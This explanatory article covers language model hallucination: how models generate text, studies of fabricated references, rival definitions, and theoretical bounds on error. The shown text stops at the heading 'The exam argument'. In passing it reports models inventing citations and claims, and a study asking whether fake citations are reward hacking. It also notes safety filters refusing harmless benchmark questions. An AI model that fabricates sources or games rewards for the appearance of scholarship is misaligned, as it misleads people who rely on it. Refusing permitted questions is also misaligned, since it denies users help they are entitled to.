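# Hallucination and Bullshit in Language Model Output: What the Terms Mean and Why People Accept the Text When It Is Expected

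## What goes wrong when fluent text is unreliable?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can produce fluent text that is false or made up. People most often call this "hallucination" or "bullshit". Computer scientists generally use "hallucination" to mean plausible output that is false or that its source does not support. Some philosophers prefer "bullshit", which Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced without concern for whether it is true.

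### How a language model writes

In the technical sense, a language model is a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook of the field, illustrate this with the opening "so long and thanks for". Given those words, a model returns a probability for each word that could follow: in their illustration 0.44 for "all" and 0.33 for "the", with much lower values for "of" or "wasn't". The program then draws one word at random, weighted by the probabilities. Suppose it draws "all". That word joins the text, the model computes a fresh set of probabilities, in which "the" now leads with 0.77, and the program draws again. The loop runs until the model generates a special marker that ends the response. (The real unit is the token, a word or piece of a word, and a setting called temperature governs how often the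 program passes over the likeliest one.)

The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the model over billions of words of text, mostly from the web, and have it predict each next word. After each wrong prediction, the training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network to make the right word more likely. The model learns many facts along with grammar, because it can't reliably continue "'A Room of One's Own' was written by" without something that amounts to knowing about Virginia Woolf. But pretraining has no separate step that checks a finished sentence against the world. Researchers disagree about whether the network tracks truth internally anyway, a question that experiments can test.

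A model that has only been pretrained is a poor assistant. When someone asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request about the theory of gravity. Developers deal with this in post-training. They first train the model on examples of instructions with suitable responses. Then they show it pairs of responses that raters have ranked, and reward it for making the preferred one more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the raters are people. Developers also train many models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

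The preferred answer in a ranked pair can be false, because it only has to be better than the rejected one. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, the preferred answer to "What is malaria?" quotes a health agency and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is." In another, about whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, the preferred answer is false.

Many assistants can also search the web or run other programs. The model generates a search command the same way it generates any other words. A program then runs the search and pastes the results into the text, and the model continues predicting from there.

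### Three references on bell-ringers

In a hypothetical case, a doctor writing about hearing loss at work asks an AI assistant for three references on church bell-ringers. The reply lists three articles, each with authors, title, journal, year, page numbers and a DOI, the code that identifies a paper online. Two of the articles exist, but the third does not, even though its citation names a real audiologist as first author and a real journal.

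The same loop produced all three. Where the training text cites a paper often, the surname makes the right title likely, and the title makes the right year likely. Where the training text contains little relevant material, the probability spreads over many plausible surnames and titles, and the model still picks one. It then conditions on its own output, so once it has written a title about bells and tinnitus, an audiology journal is the probable next item. The format stays correct throughout because every reference list on the web is an example of it, while an obscure paper may appear only a few times or never.

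Early studies fit this account. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reviews several of them, including one in which 55 percent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 percent of GPT-4's were fabricated. The fabricated references often paired real authors with made-up titles. Another study, of economics, found that reliability fell as the prompts became more specialised.

Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published papers and asked models to supply it without web search. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3 percent of responses named a paper that the team could not find in any of four indexes, and 31.8 percent were right in every detail. The doctor's one in three is therefore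 about what a recent model might have produced. The test was demanding, though, because in 50 of the passages the missing reference was itself a published fabrication, and a suitable paper may be hard to find for those passages.

Many responses mixed real and invented details. Nearly half of the references that led to a real paper had the wrong author list, typically the correct first author followed by made-up co-authors. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, at 10.2 percent, but it declined to supply a reference in 52.1 percent of its responses. Counting only the responses in which it did supply one, its fabrication rate was 21.3 percent.

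Language models have no single hallucination rate, because the rate varies widely with the model and the subject. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of 33 models on Thai law, Claude Fable 5.2 cited 4,940 sections of statutes from memory and invented one. Some small models in the same test, which rarely or never used the search tool they had, invented up to 23.8 percent of the sections they cited. Unlike biomedical research, a statute book is a closed and much-quoted body of text, and Claude Fable 5.2 is newer than any model in the biomedical test. The two results therefore don't show how much of the gap between them comes from the subject and how much from the model.

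Search reduces the problem less than one would hope. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten search-equipped systems, now mostly superseded, gave as sources. Between 3 and 13 percent were dead and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. But when the team gave three models a small tool that tests whether an address is live, confirmed dead links fell below one percent.

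The doctor's request for three references may have contributed too, since an honest reply would have given only two. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to open-weight models (ones whose developers publish the trained network) at different stages of training, with and without a request for citations. The request raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained versions but not in the original base versions, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. Post-training may reward the appearance of scholarship. Naboulsi acknowledges that models trained to follow instructions may also just supply citations when someone asks for them, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The models tested were also much weaker than the current best.

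### Why good form proves so little

Readers have had decent reasons to trust text that looks careful. A person who cites a volume number and page range has usually had the article open, and inventing the numbers takes some effort and risks disgrace. Polished prose is a weaker sign of reliability, but it takes time to write, and people who spend time on their sentences have often spent time on the substance.

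Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured how the connection between complex writing and publication changes when models make polished text easy to produce. They collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and used statistical traces in the abstracts to identify those probably written with a model's help. They scored each text's complexity by sentence length and syllables per word. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a journal or conference for papers without the traces, but a worse chance for the model-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

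Complexity is only a rough proxy for fluency, and publication is only a rough proxy for quality. The data end in June 2024, and authors who adopted models early may already have differed from the rest, so the study does not establish that the models caused the reversal. For readers and editors, the cause matters less than the correlation: complex writing used to be a weak sign of good work, but in a large and growing number of manuscripts it was a sign of poorer work.

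Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, gives the arithmetic for the doctor's list:

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid \text{perfect format})}{P(\text{invented} \mid \text{perfect format})} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{invented})} \times \frac{P(\text{perfect format} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{perfect format} \mid \text{invented})}$$

The last fraction measures how strongly the format indicates that a reference is real. With a human writer it can be well above one, because a careless or dishonest reference tends to have something missing. With a capable model the numerator and denominator are both close to one, so the fraction is too. If two in three of the model's references are real, the odds that a given reference is real stay at about two to one after the doctor looks at the formatting.

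Tone is also a poor guide to accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a working session in which Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables from a researcher's result files and three made-up claims about the research project, all in the same confident tone. The researcher caught the error by noticing that the account of the experiment was incoherent and then opening the source documents. Closer attention to style would not have revealed it. This is a single session, recorded because it went wrong, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

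### What the two names suggest

Calling the third reference a hallucination likens it to a lapse of perception. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who argued for the rival term in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), think the comparison misleads policymakers and the public. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they give the example of Macbeth, whose normally reliable eyes fail him when he sees a dagger that is not there. If the model is like that, the third reference comes from a fault in a system that otherwise reports the world, and the fix is to repair that system, for example with better training data or better search.

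Calling it bullshit attributes the errors to what the program does all the time, which on this view is to produce convincing text. The label then also covers the two real references, because the same process produced them without regard for whether they were real. Better training might make the errors rarer, but the remedy is mainly for people to check the output or keep the program away from jobs that depend on truth. The Scientific American article adds that describing a machine as hallucinating can draw attention away from the responsibility of those who built it and those who relied on it.

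The record on Thai statutes is consistent with the view that the fault can be repaired, since it has almost disappeared there. But the record doesn't refute the view that models produce text with no concern for truth, because such a model can still be right 4,939 times out of 4,940 if it was trained on enough accurate text.

### Expecting it, and putting up with it

People who know these systems often say that such errors are to be expected. "Expected" can mean several things, with different consequences.

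Expecting errors can mean predicting them, as when a doctor reads a chat service's small notice that AI may make mistakes and predicts that the assistant will sometimes err. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, points out that nobody knows how these notices affect public trust. Their practical value is limited in any case, because a general prediction that some references will be wrong does not identify which ones.

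A list of references can also be a requirement. The doctor may be filling in a grant application with a box for at least three items of key literature, and the funder expects the box to have something in it. Expected text is text that a role, a rule or a habit calls for, such as an annual report, an official statement or a list of references. The people who demand it may have no view on whether it will be true. If nobody reads the list, an invented article meets the requirement as well as a real one.

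A false statement may also mislead no one because everyone knows it is not meant literally, as when a letter closes with "your obedient servant." References have no such convention. A citation presents the article as existing, even if a notice warns that the text may contain mistakes.

Accepting a false text can likewise mean being deceived by it or tolerating it. If the doctor believes the third article exists and cites it, the doctor has been deceived, in the sense of holding a false belief because of the text, whether or not anyone intended that. If the doctor tries the DOI, finds that it leads nowhere and keeps the reference because the form requires three, the doctor is tolerating a known falsehood. Another doctor who suspects that something in the list is wrong but doesn't check is knowingly tolerating a risk, which is easier to live with and probably more common.

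Text that one person tolerates despite its unreliability can deceive the next person, since the funder's reviewer sees only a tidy list. This may also have happened with some published papers. In an earlier audit of the biomedical literature, Topaz and colleagues found a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Readers can't tell from the paper whether its authors believed those 18 references were real, doubted them or never checked.

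The difference matters for any remedy, because better information helps someone who has been deceived, but someone who tolerates the falsehood already has the information and lacks a reason to act on it. It also matters for the philosophical dispute over whether bullshit is still bullshit when everyone expects it. The answer depends on whether they predict it, require it or have stopped taking it literally, and a person can do any one of these without the other two.

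## What do computer scientists mean by hallucination?

Computer scientists first used "hallucination" for something they wanted a program to do. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, trace the word to computer vision around 2000, where it meant adding plausible detail to an image. Given a small, blurred photograph, a program would invent extra pixels, and the result could be more useful than the original. Researchers also used the word for filling in missing parts of a picture.

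Computer scientists began using the word for an error when programs started to describe images. If a captioning program mentioned a dog that was not in the photograph, it had hallucinated the dog. This use spread to machine translation, where Koehn and Knowles wrote in 2017 of output that was "quite fluent but entirely unrelated to the input". It also spread to summarisation, where it meant a summary that did not match its document. In each of these tasks, a checker can compare the output with the original photograph, sentence or document.

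People often ask chatbots questions without supplying a source document. If someone asks when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa, for example, a wrong date can only conflict with the facts. "Hallucination" came to cover these errors too. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions of the term outside computer science before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. After that, authors in medicine, law and other fields wrote their own.

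### Agreement with a source and agreement with the world

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), a review by Ji and colleagues, defines hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and calls this the standard definition. The review distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic hallucinations, which add something that nobody can verify from the source.

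Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, gives an example of each. If the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021, the hallucination is intrinsic. If the summary adds that China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the source never mentions, the hallucination is extrinsic.

The statement about China may well be true, but it is still a hallucination under this definition because the source is the only standard. This suits an editor who wants a summary to contain only what the document contains, but most people think of a hallucination as something false. Researchers therefore also distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with a given source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. If a misprint in the source puts the Ebola approval in 2009, a summary that repeats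 the date is faithful but false. If the summary silently changes the date to 2019, it is true but no longer agrees with the source.

Authors define even these terms differently. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as one that conflicts with the training data or with reality. If the sentence about Chinese trials is true, it is an extrinsic hallucination under Ji and colleagues' definition but may not be a hallucination under Cossio's.

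### The bixonimania papers

In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented an eye disease called bixonimania. Blue light from screens supposedly caused it, and its symptoms were sore eyes and dark skin around them. The team posted two papers about it on a preprint server under false names and filled them with clues from which a human reader could see they were fake. The lead author's university and city did not exist, and the acknowledgements thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy. The name was another clue, because doctors use the ending "-mania" only in psychiatry. According to Mind Matters, which draws on a report in Nature, major AI systems were repeating the invention as fact within weeks, although the papers contained the words "this entire paper is made up".

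Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". People missed the clues too. An article in Cureus, a peer-reviewed medical journal, cited one of the preprints, and the journal later retracted the article. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* presents the episode as a sign of how vulnerable both the systems and their users are to misinformation, even when it is obvious.

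Suppose a chatbot finds one of the preprints through a web search and tells a user that blue light causes bixonimania. The answer matches its source but is false, so it is faithful but not factual. By the standard definition, the chatbot has not hallucinated, though a patient with sore eyes would be unlikely to agree.

The verdict is also a little too favorable to the chatbot, because the source contains a disclaimer. An answer that omits the disclaimer matches most of the paper but is unfaithful to the one sentence that matters. If the chatbot learned about the disease in training and did not search, there is no source document to compare its answer with, so the answer can only be judged on factuality. For assistants that do search, the case shows that checking an answer against retrieved pages is not enough to establish that it is true, because an answer that matches a page perfectly is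 still no truer than the page.

### Hundreds of definitions

Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases up to October 2023 and found 3,753 records, of which 333 defined hallucination for language models, either in their own words or by citing another paper. The definitions differed, and some contradicted each other. Papers on translation alone described hallucinated output as irrelevant, inadequate or abnormal.

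Venkit and colleagues (2024) audited 103 publications in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text, and surveyed 171 practitioners. According to the summary in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026), Venkit and colleagues found the same drift in meaning, and also a gap between how researchers define hallucination and how affected users experience it. A definition that only compares an output with a reference text does not cover whether the reader noticed the error or acted on it.

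Researchers still define hallucination inconsistently. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors the team surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, such as a model answering "I don't know", but only four reported having done so in their own work. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* also finds inconsistent and even contradictory definitions in its field, where the kind of invented detail that was welcome in the photographs of 2000 is dangerous.

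The broadest definition comes from theory. Xu and colleagues (2024), whose argument Cossio sets out, imagine a function $f$ that gives the one correct output for every possible input $s$. A model $h$ hallucinates if it ever departs from that function:

$$\exists s:\; h(s) \neq f(s)$$

They prove that hallucination in this sense is inevitable. The core of the proof is a diagonal argument. List all the models, $h_1, h_2, h_3$ and so on, and all the inputs, $s_1, s_2, s_3$ and so on. Now define the correct output for $s_1$ as something other than what $h_1$ produces, the correct output for $s_2$ as something other than what $h_2$ produces, and continue down the list. Every model is then wrong at least once. (The full proof also covers each model at every stage of its training.)

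This result supports much less than people claim when they cite it, as they sometimes do, as proof that language models can never be stopped from making things up. The proof constructs its "truth" to contradict the models, so it doesn't estimate how often a real model errs on real questions. The result also depends on the definition of hallucination. Since only $f(s)$ counts as correct, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination wherever $f(s)$ is something else. Kim and colleagues would reserve the word for confident errors. On their definition, a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would be useless but would never hallucinate, so the theorem would not apply to it.

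### Objections from psychiatry

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, such as a voice in a silent room. Maleki and colleagues report two objections that Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo raised in the journal Schizophrenia Bulletin to using the word for language models. The first is that a language model has no senses, so it cannot perceive anything falsely, and its errors come from its data and prompts. The second is that the word links a machine's faults to a symptom of schizophrenia, which may set back efforts to reduce the stigma of mental illness. Østergaard and Nielbo prefer narrower labels such as "non sequitur" or "hasty generalization", according to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*.

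Ji and colleagues had justified the word by a resemblance. A hallucination feels real to the person who has it, and hallucinated text is hard to tell from sound text at first glance. The resemblance is genuine, but the one who has trouble telling the difference is the reader. It gives no reason to think that anything like a hallucination goes on in the model. (Philosophers such as Hicks and colleagues object to the word for another reason, the model's supposed indifference to truth.)

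Several clinicians prefer "confabulation", the medical term for filling a gap in memory with an invented account, without intent to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that a model makes things up rather than seeing something that is absent. They concede that their word is less familiar and less evocative. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, agree about chatbots but make a partial exception for speech recognition. Programs such as OpenAI's Whisper turn sound into text and sometimes insert words that nobody spoke, especially during silence or background noise. De Boer and colleagues find "hallucination" more fitting here because there is at least an incoming signal to misread, but they use the word only to describe what the program does, not to suggest that it hears.

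The term "confabulation" also raises concerns about stigma, as Maleki and colleagues point out, because doctors use it for a symptom of dementia and Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder. Patients who confabulate are conscious and typically believe their own account, though Smith and colleagues hold that the word does not imply consciousness. If a lack of perception rules out "hallucination", a lack of belief should count against "confabulation", unless models have something like beliefs, which researchers dispute. De Boer and colleagues limit the comparison to outward behaviour, which is safer, but "hallucination" could be defended in the same way.

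Maleki and colleagues lean towards "fact fabrication", which has no clinical associations. One paper they review defines it as inventing inaccurate information that is not in the training data. That definition fits the doctor's made-up reference on bell-ringers but not bixonimania, which Thunström's team fabricated and the chatbots passed on. Other papers in the review use "fabrication" for almost any plausible text that may be inaccurate. In research, the word also means the offence of making up data, so it can suggest that someone is to blame.

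### Two meanings of confabulation

Those who have adopted "confabulation" disagree about what it covers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the program's random draws. In their example, a model asked with identical instructions about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. Their definition excludes cases in which a model is consistently wrong because its training data contained a mistake.

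Variation of this kind is measurable. The team draws ten answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of spread. In its simplest form, with $p_i$ as the share of answers in group $i$, this is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If all ten answers mean the same thing, $H$ is zero. If five name G12C and five name G12D, $H$ is about 0.69. A high value is a sign that the model may be confabulating. A chatbot that endorses bixonimania every time scores zero, which is why Müller and colleagues describe consistent errors as invisible to detectors of this type.

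Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" differently. They put a question to a model in many equivalent forms, with varied instructions and settings. If the original answer was wrong but some version brings out the correct one, they call the error a semantic illusion. If no version brings out the correct answer or an expression of uncertainty, they call it a confabulation. Under their definitions, the sotorasib error, which Farquhar and colleagues give as an example of a confabulation, is a semantic illusion because the right answer turns up in some runs. A misconception that survives every rephrasing is a confabulation, though Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors. Yarin Gal of the University of Oxford is an author of both papers.

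The two senses overlap because Kim and colleagues require the model to be wrong every time, but not to give the same wrong answer. If the doctor repeatedly asked for a third article on bell-ringers and got a different invented title each time, the titles would be confabulations in both senses. The idea behind both is that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues look for answers that vary, while Kim and colleagues look for errors that persist however the question is worded.

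Researchers show the same confusion in classifying an error known from psychology. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they often answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues treat this as the model case of a semantic illusion, which they contrast with confabulation, but De Boer and colleagues list it among the conditions under which ChatGPT confabulates. De Boer and colleagues also hold that a model repeating an error from its training data is merely "misinformed", so for them bixonimania is not a confabulation, at least when the chatbot learned it in training.

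| Definition | Chatbot repeats bixonimania as real | Sotorasib answer is wrong in some runs | Answer is "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination as unfaithfulness to a source (Ji and colleagues) | No, apart from the missing disclaimer | Does not apply without a source | No |
| Hallucination as any departure from the correct output (Xu and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confabulation (Farquhar and colleagues) | No, if the error comes from bad training data | Yes | No |
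| Confabulation (Kim and colleagues) | Yes, if no rephrasing corrects it | No | No |

### How the definition changes the rate

The reported hallucination rate for the same model can vary widely depending on the definition used. Kim and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on general-knowledge questions without any documents to consult, and sorted the questions each model had failed. When the instructions only demanded an answer, 62 of every 100 failed questions were semantic illusions, 36 were confabulations and 2 showed expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the count became 64 semantic illusions, 4 confabulations and 32 cases of uncertainty.

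The number of confabulations fell by a factor of nine, but someone who calls every failure a hallucination would report 100 both times. Someone who counts only confident errors, as Kim and colleagues do, would report 98 the first time and 68 the second.

The lower figure can leave out confident false answers, because the team's rules remove a question from the hallucination count if the model expresses uncertainty under any of the test conditions. The person who asked the original question would still see the false answer. Kim and colleagues single out confident errors because they give the reader no cue to check, and by that reasoning many of the 32 should have stayed in the count. The labels are better at showing what the model could have answered than at measuring what users saw.

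Separating semantic illusions from confabulations is useful for diagnosis. The team examined seven methods that use signs of uncertainty to catch errors. Under the first set of instructions, these methods corrected 29.5 percent of the semantic illusions they flagged and only 3.9 percent of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside information did better on confabulations, correcting about 20 percent. A developer with only an overall error rate would not know which of these remedies to use. The number of confabulations is still an upper limit on the knowledge the model lacks, because one more rephrasing of a question can always turn up a right answer. The models tested are also far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the proportions may not apply to newer models.

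The fabrication rate also depends on whether abstentions count in the total. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8's rate roughly doubles when one leaves out the responses that supplied no reference. The lower rate is more useful to someone who asks many questions and wants few false answers overall, and the higher rate to someone who has been given a reference and wonders whether it exists.

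### Reliability in late 2026

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a model that answers a question correctly once will do so again. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested this with 544 elementary questions, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The team kept a family only if at least three out of four people had solved its first question and at least one of a panel of earlier models had made mistakes on its questions. Each of 18 models then answered every question six times, without search or other tools.

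On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. The team also calculated the chance that a model would get a whole family right, with four tries at each of the four variants. For the same five models, that chance averaged 86 percent, ranging from 80.5 for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The stricter score punishes small lapses heavily. Suppose a model gets one question right in five of its six attempts. Its accuracy on a single try is 83 percent, but the chance that four attempts drawn from the six are all correct is much lower:

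$$\binom{5}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4} = \frac{5}{15} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The family's score is the product of four such numbers. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 2.2 percent of tries wrong. If those errors were scattered at random, it would get 16 tries in a row right only about 70 percent of the time, since $0.978^{16} \approx 0.70$. Its actual score is higher, at 92.4 percent, because its errors cluster on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. A detector that looks for answers changing between runs would miss most of these errors. Weaker models' answers vary more between runs. Across all 18 models, this variation accounted for roughly half of the shortfall in the strict score.

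The questions behind these figures test perception, counting and simple reasoning and require little recall of facts, so the figures are not hallucination rates in the usual sense. Misreading pictures caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. Individual human raters also made mistakes, getting 90.8 percent of the first questions in the final families right, and nobody tested whether they would do so repeatedly. Three of the four raters named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened, though that question did not make the final set.

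Even on this benchmark, scores depend on how non-answers are counted. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure because, they argue, no model should refuse such harmless questions. The provider's safety filters caused these refusals, not the model admitting ignorance. They occurred in 1.6 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts and lowered its strict score from 67.4 to 63.0 percent.

Counting only confident errors, as Kim and colleagues propose, would make a bigger difference, and Anthropic's models would benefit most. They expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 percent of the failed cases that an AI judge examined, compared with 14 percent for Google's and 7 percent for OpenAI's. A second judge put the figures at 26, 10 and 6 percent. It is less clear whether this hedging helps users. Kelly and colleagues did not label the correct answers, so Anthropic's models may hedge just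 as often when they are right, in which case a hedge would not help a reader spot an error.

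## Why do models answer when they do not know?

A language model can always decline to answer, but often it doesn't. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that pretraining produces a model that guesses, even if every sentence in the training text is true. The paper adds that developers then judge models by tests on which guessing raises the score, so they have little reason to train the habit out.

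### From judging statements to producing them

Kalai and colleagues begin their argument by comparing the production of true statements with an easier task they call "Is-It-Valid", in which a program classifies a statement as valid or as an error. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training text, which the proof assumes is free of errors. The other half are plausible errors picked at random.

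Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let $|V|$ be the number of valid statements and $|E|$ the number of plausible errors. The program accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and otherwise rejects it. Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the share of the test that it misclassifies, and $\text{err}$ for the share of errors in the text that the model itself generates. Then

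$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The factor of two arises differently on each side of the cutoff. Above it, each false statement that the program wrongly accepts makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much. Below it, the true statements that the program wrongly rejects make up half as large a share of the test as of real text. A model that matches its training text puts about as much probability below the cutoff as real text does. Each true statement there gets at most $1/|E|$, so together they get at most $|V|/|E|$. The model must put the rest of that probability on false statements.

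The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cutoff and the share of real text that does. It is a weak measure of miscalibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30 percent of the days when they forecast a 30 percent chance of rain. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero because, whenever $\delta$ is not zero, scaling the probabilities above the cutoff up or down would improve the model's predictions.

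Suppose that real text consists of the birthdays of 1,000 people, all mentioned equally often, and that the training data covered 800 of them. A calibrated model puts 80 percent of its probability on those 800 birthdays and spreads the other 20 percent evenly over all 365 dates for each of the remaining 200 people. Each of those guesses falls just below the cutoff, so the program rejects them all, including the 200 true ones, which make up 10 percent of the test. There are 364 errors for every true statement and $\delta$ is zero, so the bound is 20 percent minus 0.3 percentage points, or 19.7 percent. The model's actual error rate is 19.9 percent.

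### Facts seen only once

A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how many birthdays are missing from a real training set. If one in five of a birdwatcher's sightings is of a species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to one not yet seen is about one in five. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applied this to facts that no rule can predict, such as who ate what for lunch. The later paper extended the result to models that respond to questions and can say "I don't know".

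If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the bound implies that a model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. This holds only for base models, the ones that have been through pretraining and nothing else. In full, with $\text{sr}$ as the share of the $N$ training examples that appear once, and 364 wrong dates for each person,

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

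With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, a fraction of one fifth gives a bound of 18 percent. If there are only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90, which makes the bound uninformative.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not stop a model from guessing. A calibrated base model learns how often people decline to answer. When asked for a birthday it has never seen, it declines at that same rate and picks a date the rest of the time.

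Experiments support the general relationship but not the exact formula. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that the coefficients linking once-seen facts, calibration and hallucination varied too much between types of model and data to treat the bound as an equation. The theory also needs assumptions about how the unseen facts are distributed. *Innovation* (2026) shows that one version of Kalai and Vempala's bound becomes vacuous when the training corpus is large enough relative to the pool of unseen statements, and that avoiding this requires a further assumption about regular probabilities.

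### Errors that the bound does not explain

The doctor's invented article on bell-ringers is probably not one of these once-seen facts. As Kalai and Vempala point out, people publish to be noticed, and even an uncited paper tends to appear on its author's CV, a university page and several indexes. Few references should therefore appear only once, and the bound for them should be close to zero. Yet models are well known for making up references.

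Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument published in Nature. They suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. This is plausible, but it is a separate explanation that the birthday theorem does not support.

Models also make mistakes that have nothing to do with rare facts. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word in chunks, as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer, 1. The paper's general inequality allows for such errors, because a poor model is also bad at telling valid statements from invalid ones.

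The argument from rare facts also doesn't cover unfaithful summaries. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a document it was given, since one could check the summary against the document and filter out the mistakes. The proofs assume perfect training text, so errors learned from false text, such as the bixonimania papers, add to those the bound predicts.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

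Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Their result applies to calibrated models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that would never hallucinate. It answers a fixed list of questions from stored answers, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Its output is very different from its training text, so $\delta$ is large and the bound allows an error rate of zero.

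Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach the opposite conclusion because under their definition even "I don't know" can be a hallucination. They also strengthen their diagonal argument to show that each model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. They define the correct output for the hundredth input as one that none of the first hundred models produces, and likewise for every other input. The hundredth model is therefore wrong on the hundredth input and every later one.

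A model can make infinitely many errors and still rarely make one in use, since infinitely many possible inputs are longer than anything a person will ever type. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a slightly stronger form of the theorem but holds that the errors can be made negligible in practice. Cossio treats inevitability as settled and infers that models can't eliminate hallucination by checking themselves and need outside safeguards. The safeguards may well be sensible, but the theorem only weakly supports them.

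If a model may abstain, the theoretical question is how much it can answer without ever being wrong. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) formulates this as a trade-off, because a system that abstains on every input never hallucinates but also answers nothing. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the research, makes the similar point that accuracy will never reach 100 percent because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, but a model can abstain on those. The practical question is why models don't abstain more often.

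### The exam argument

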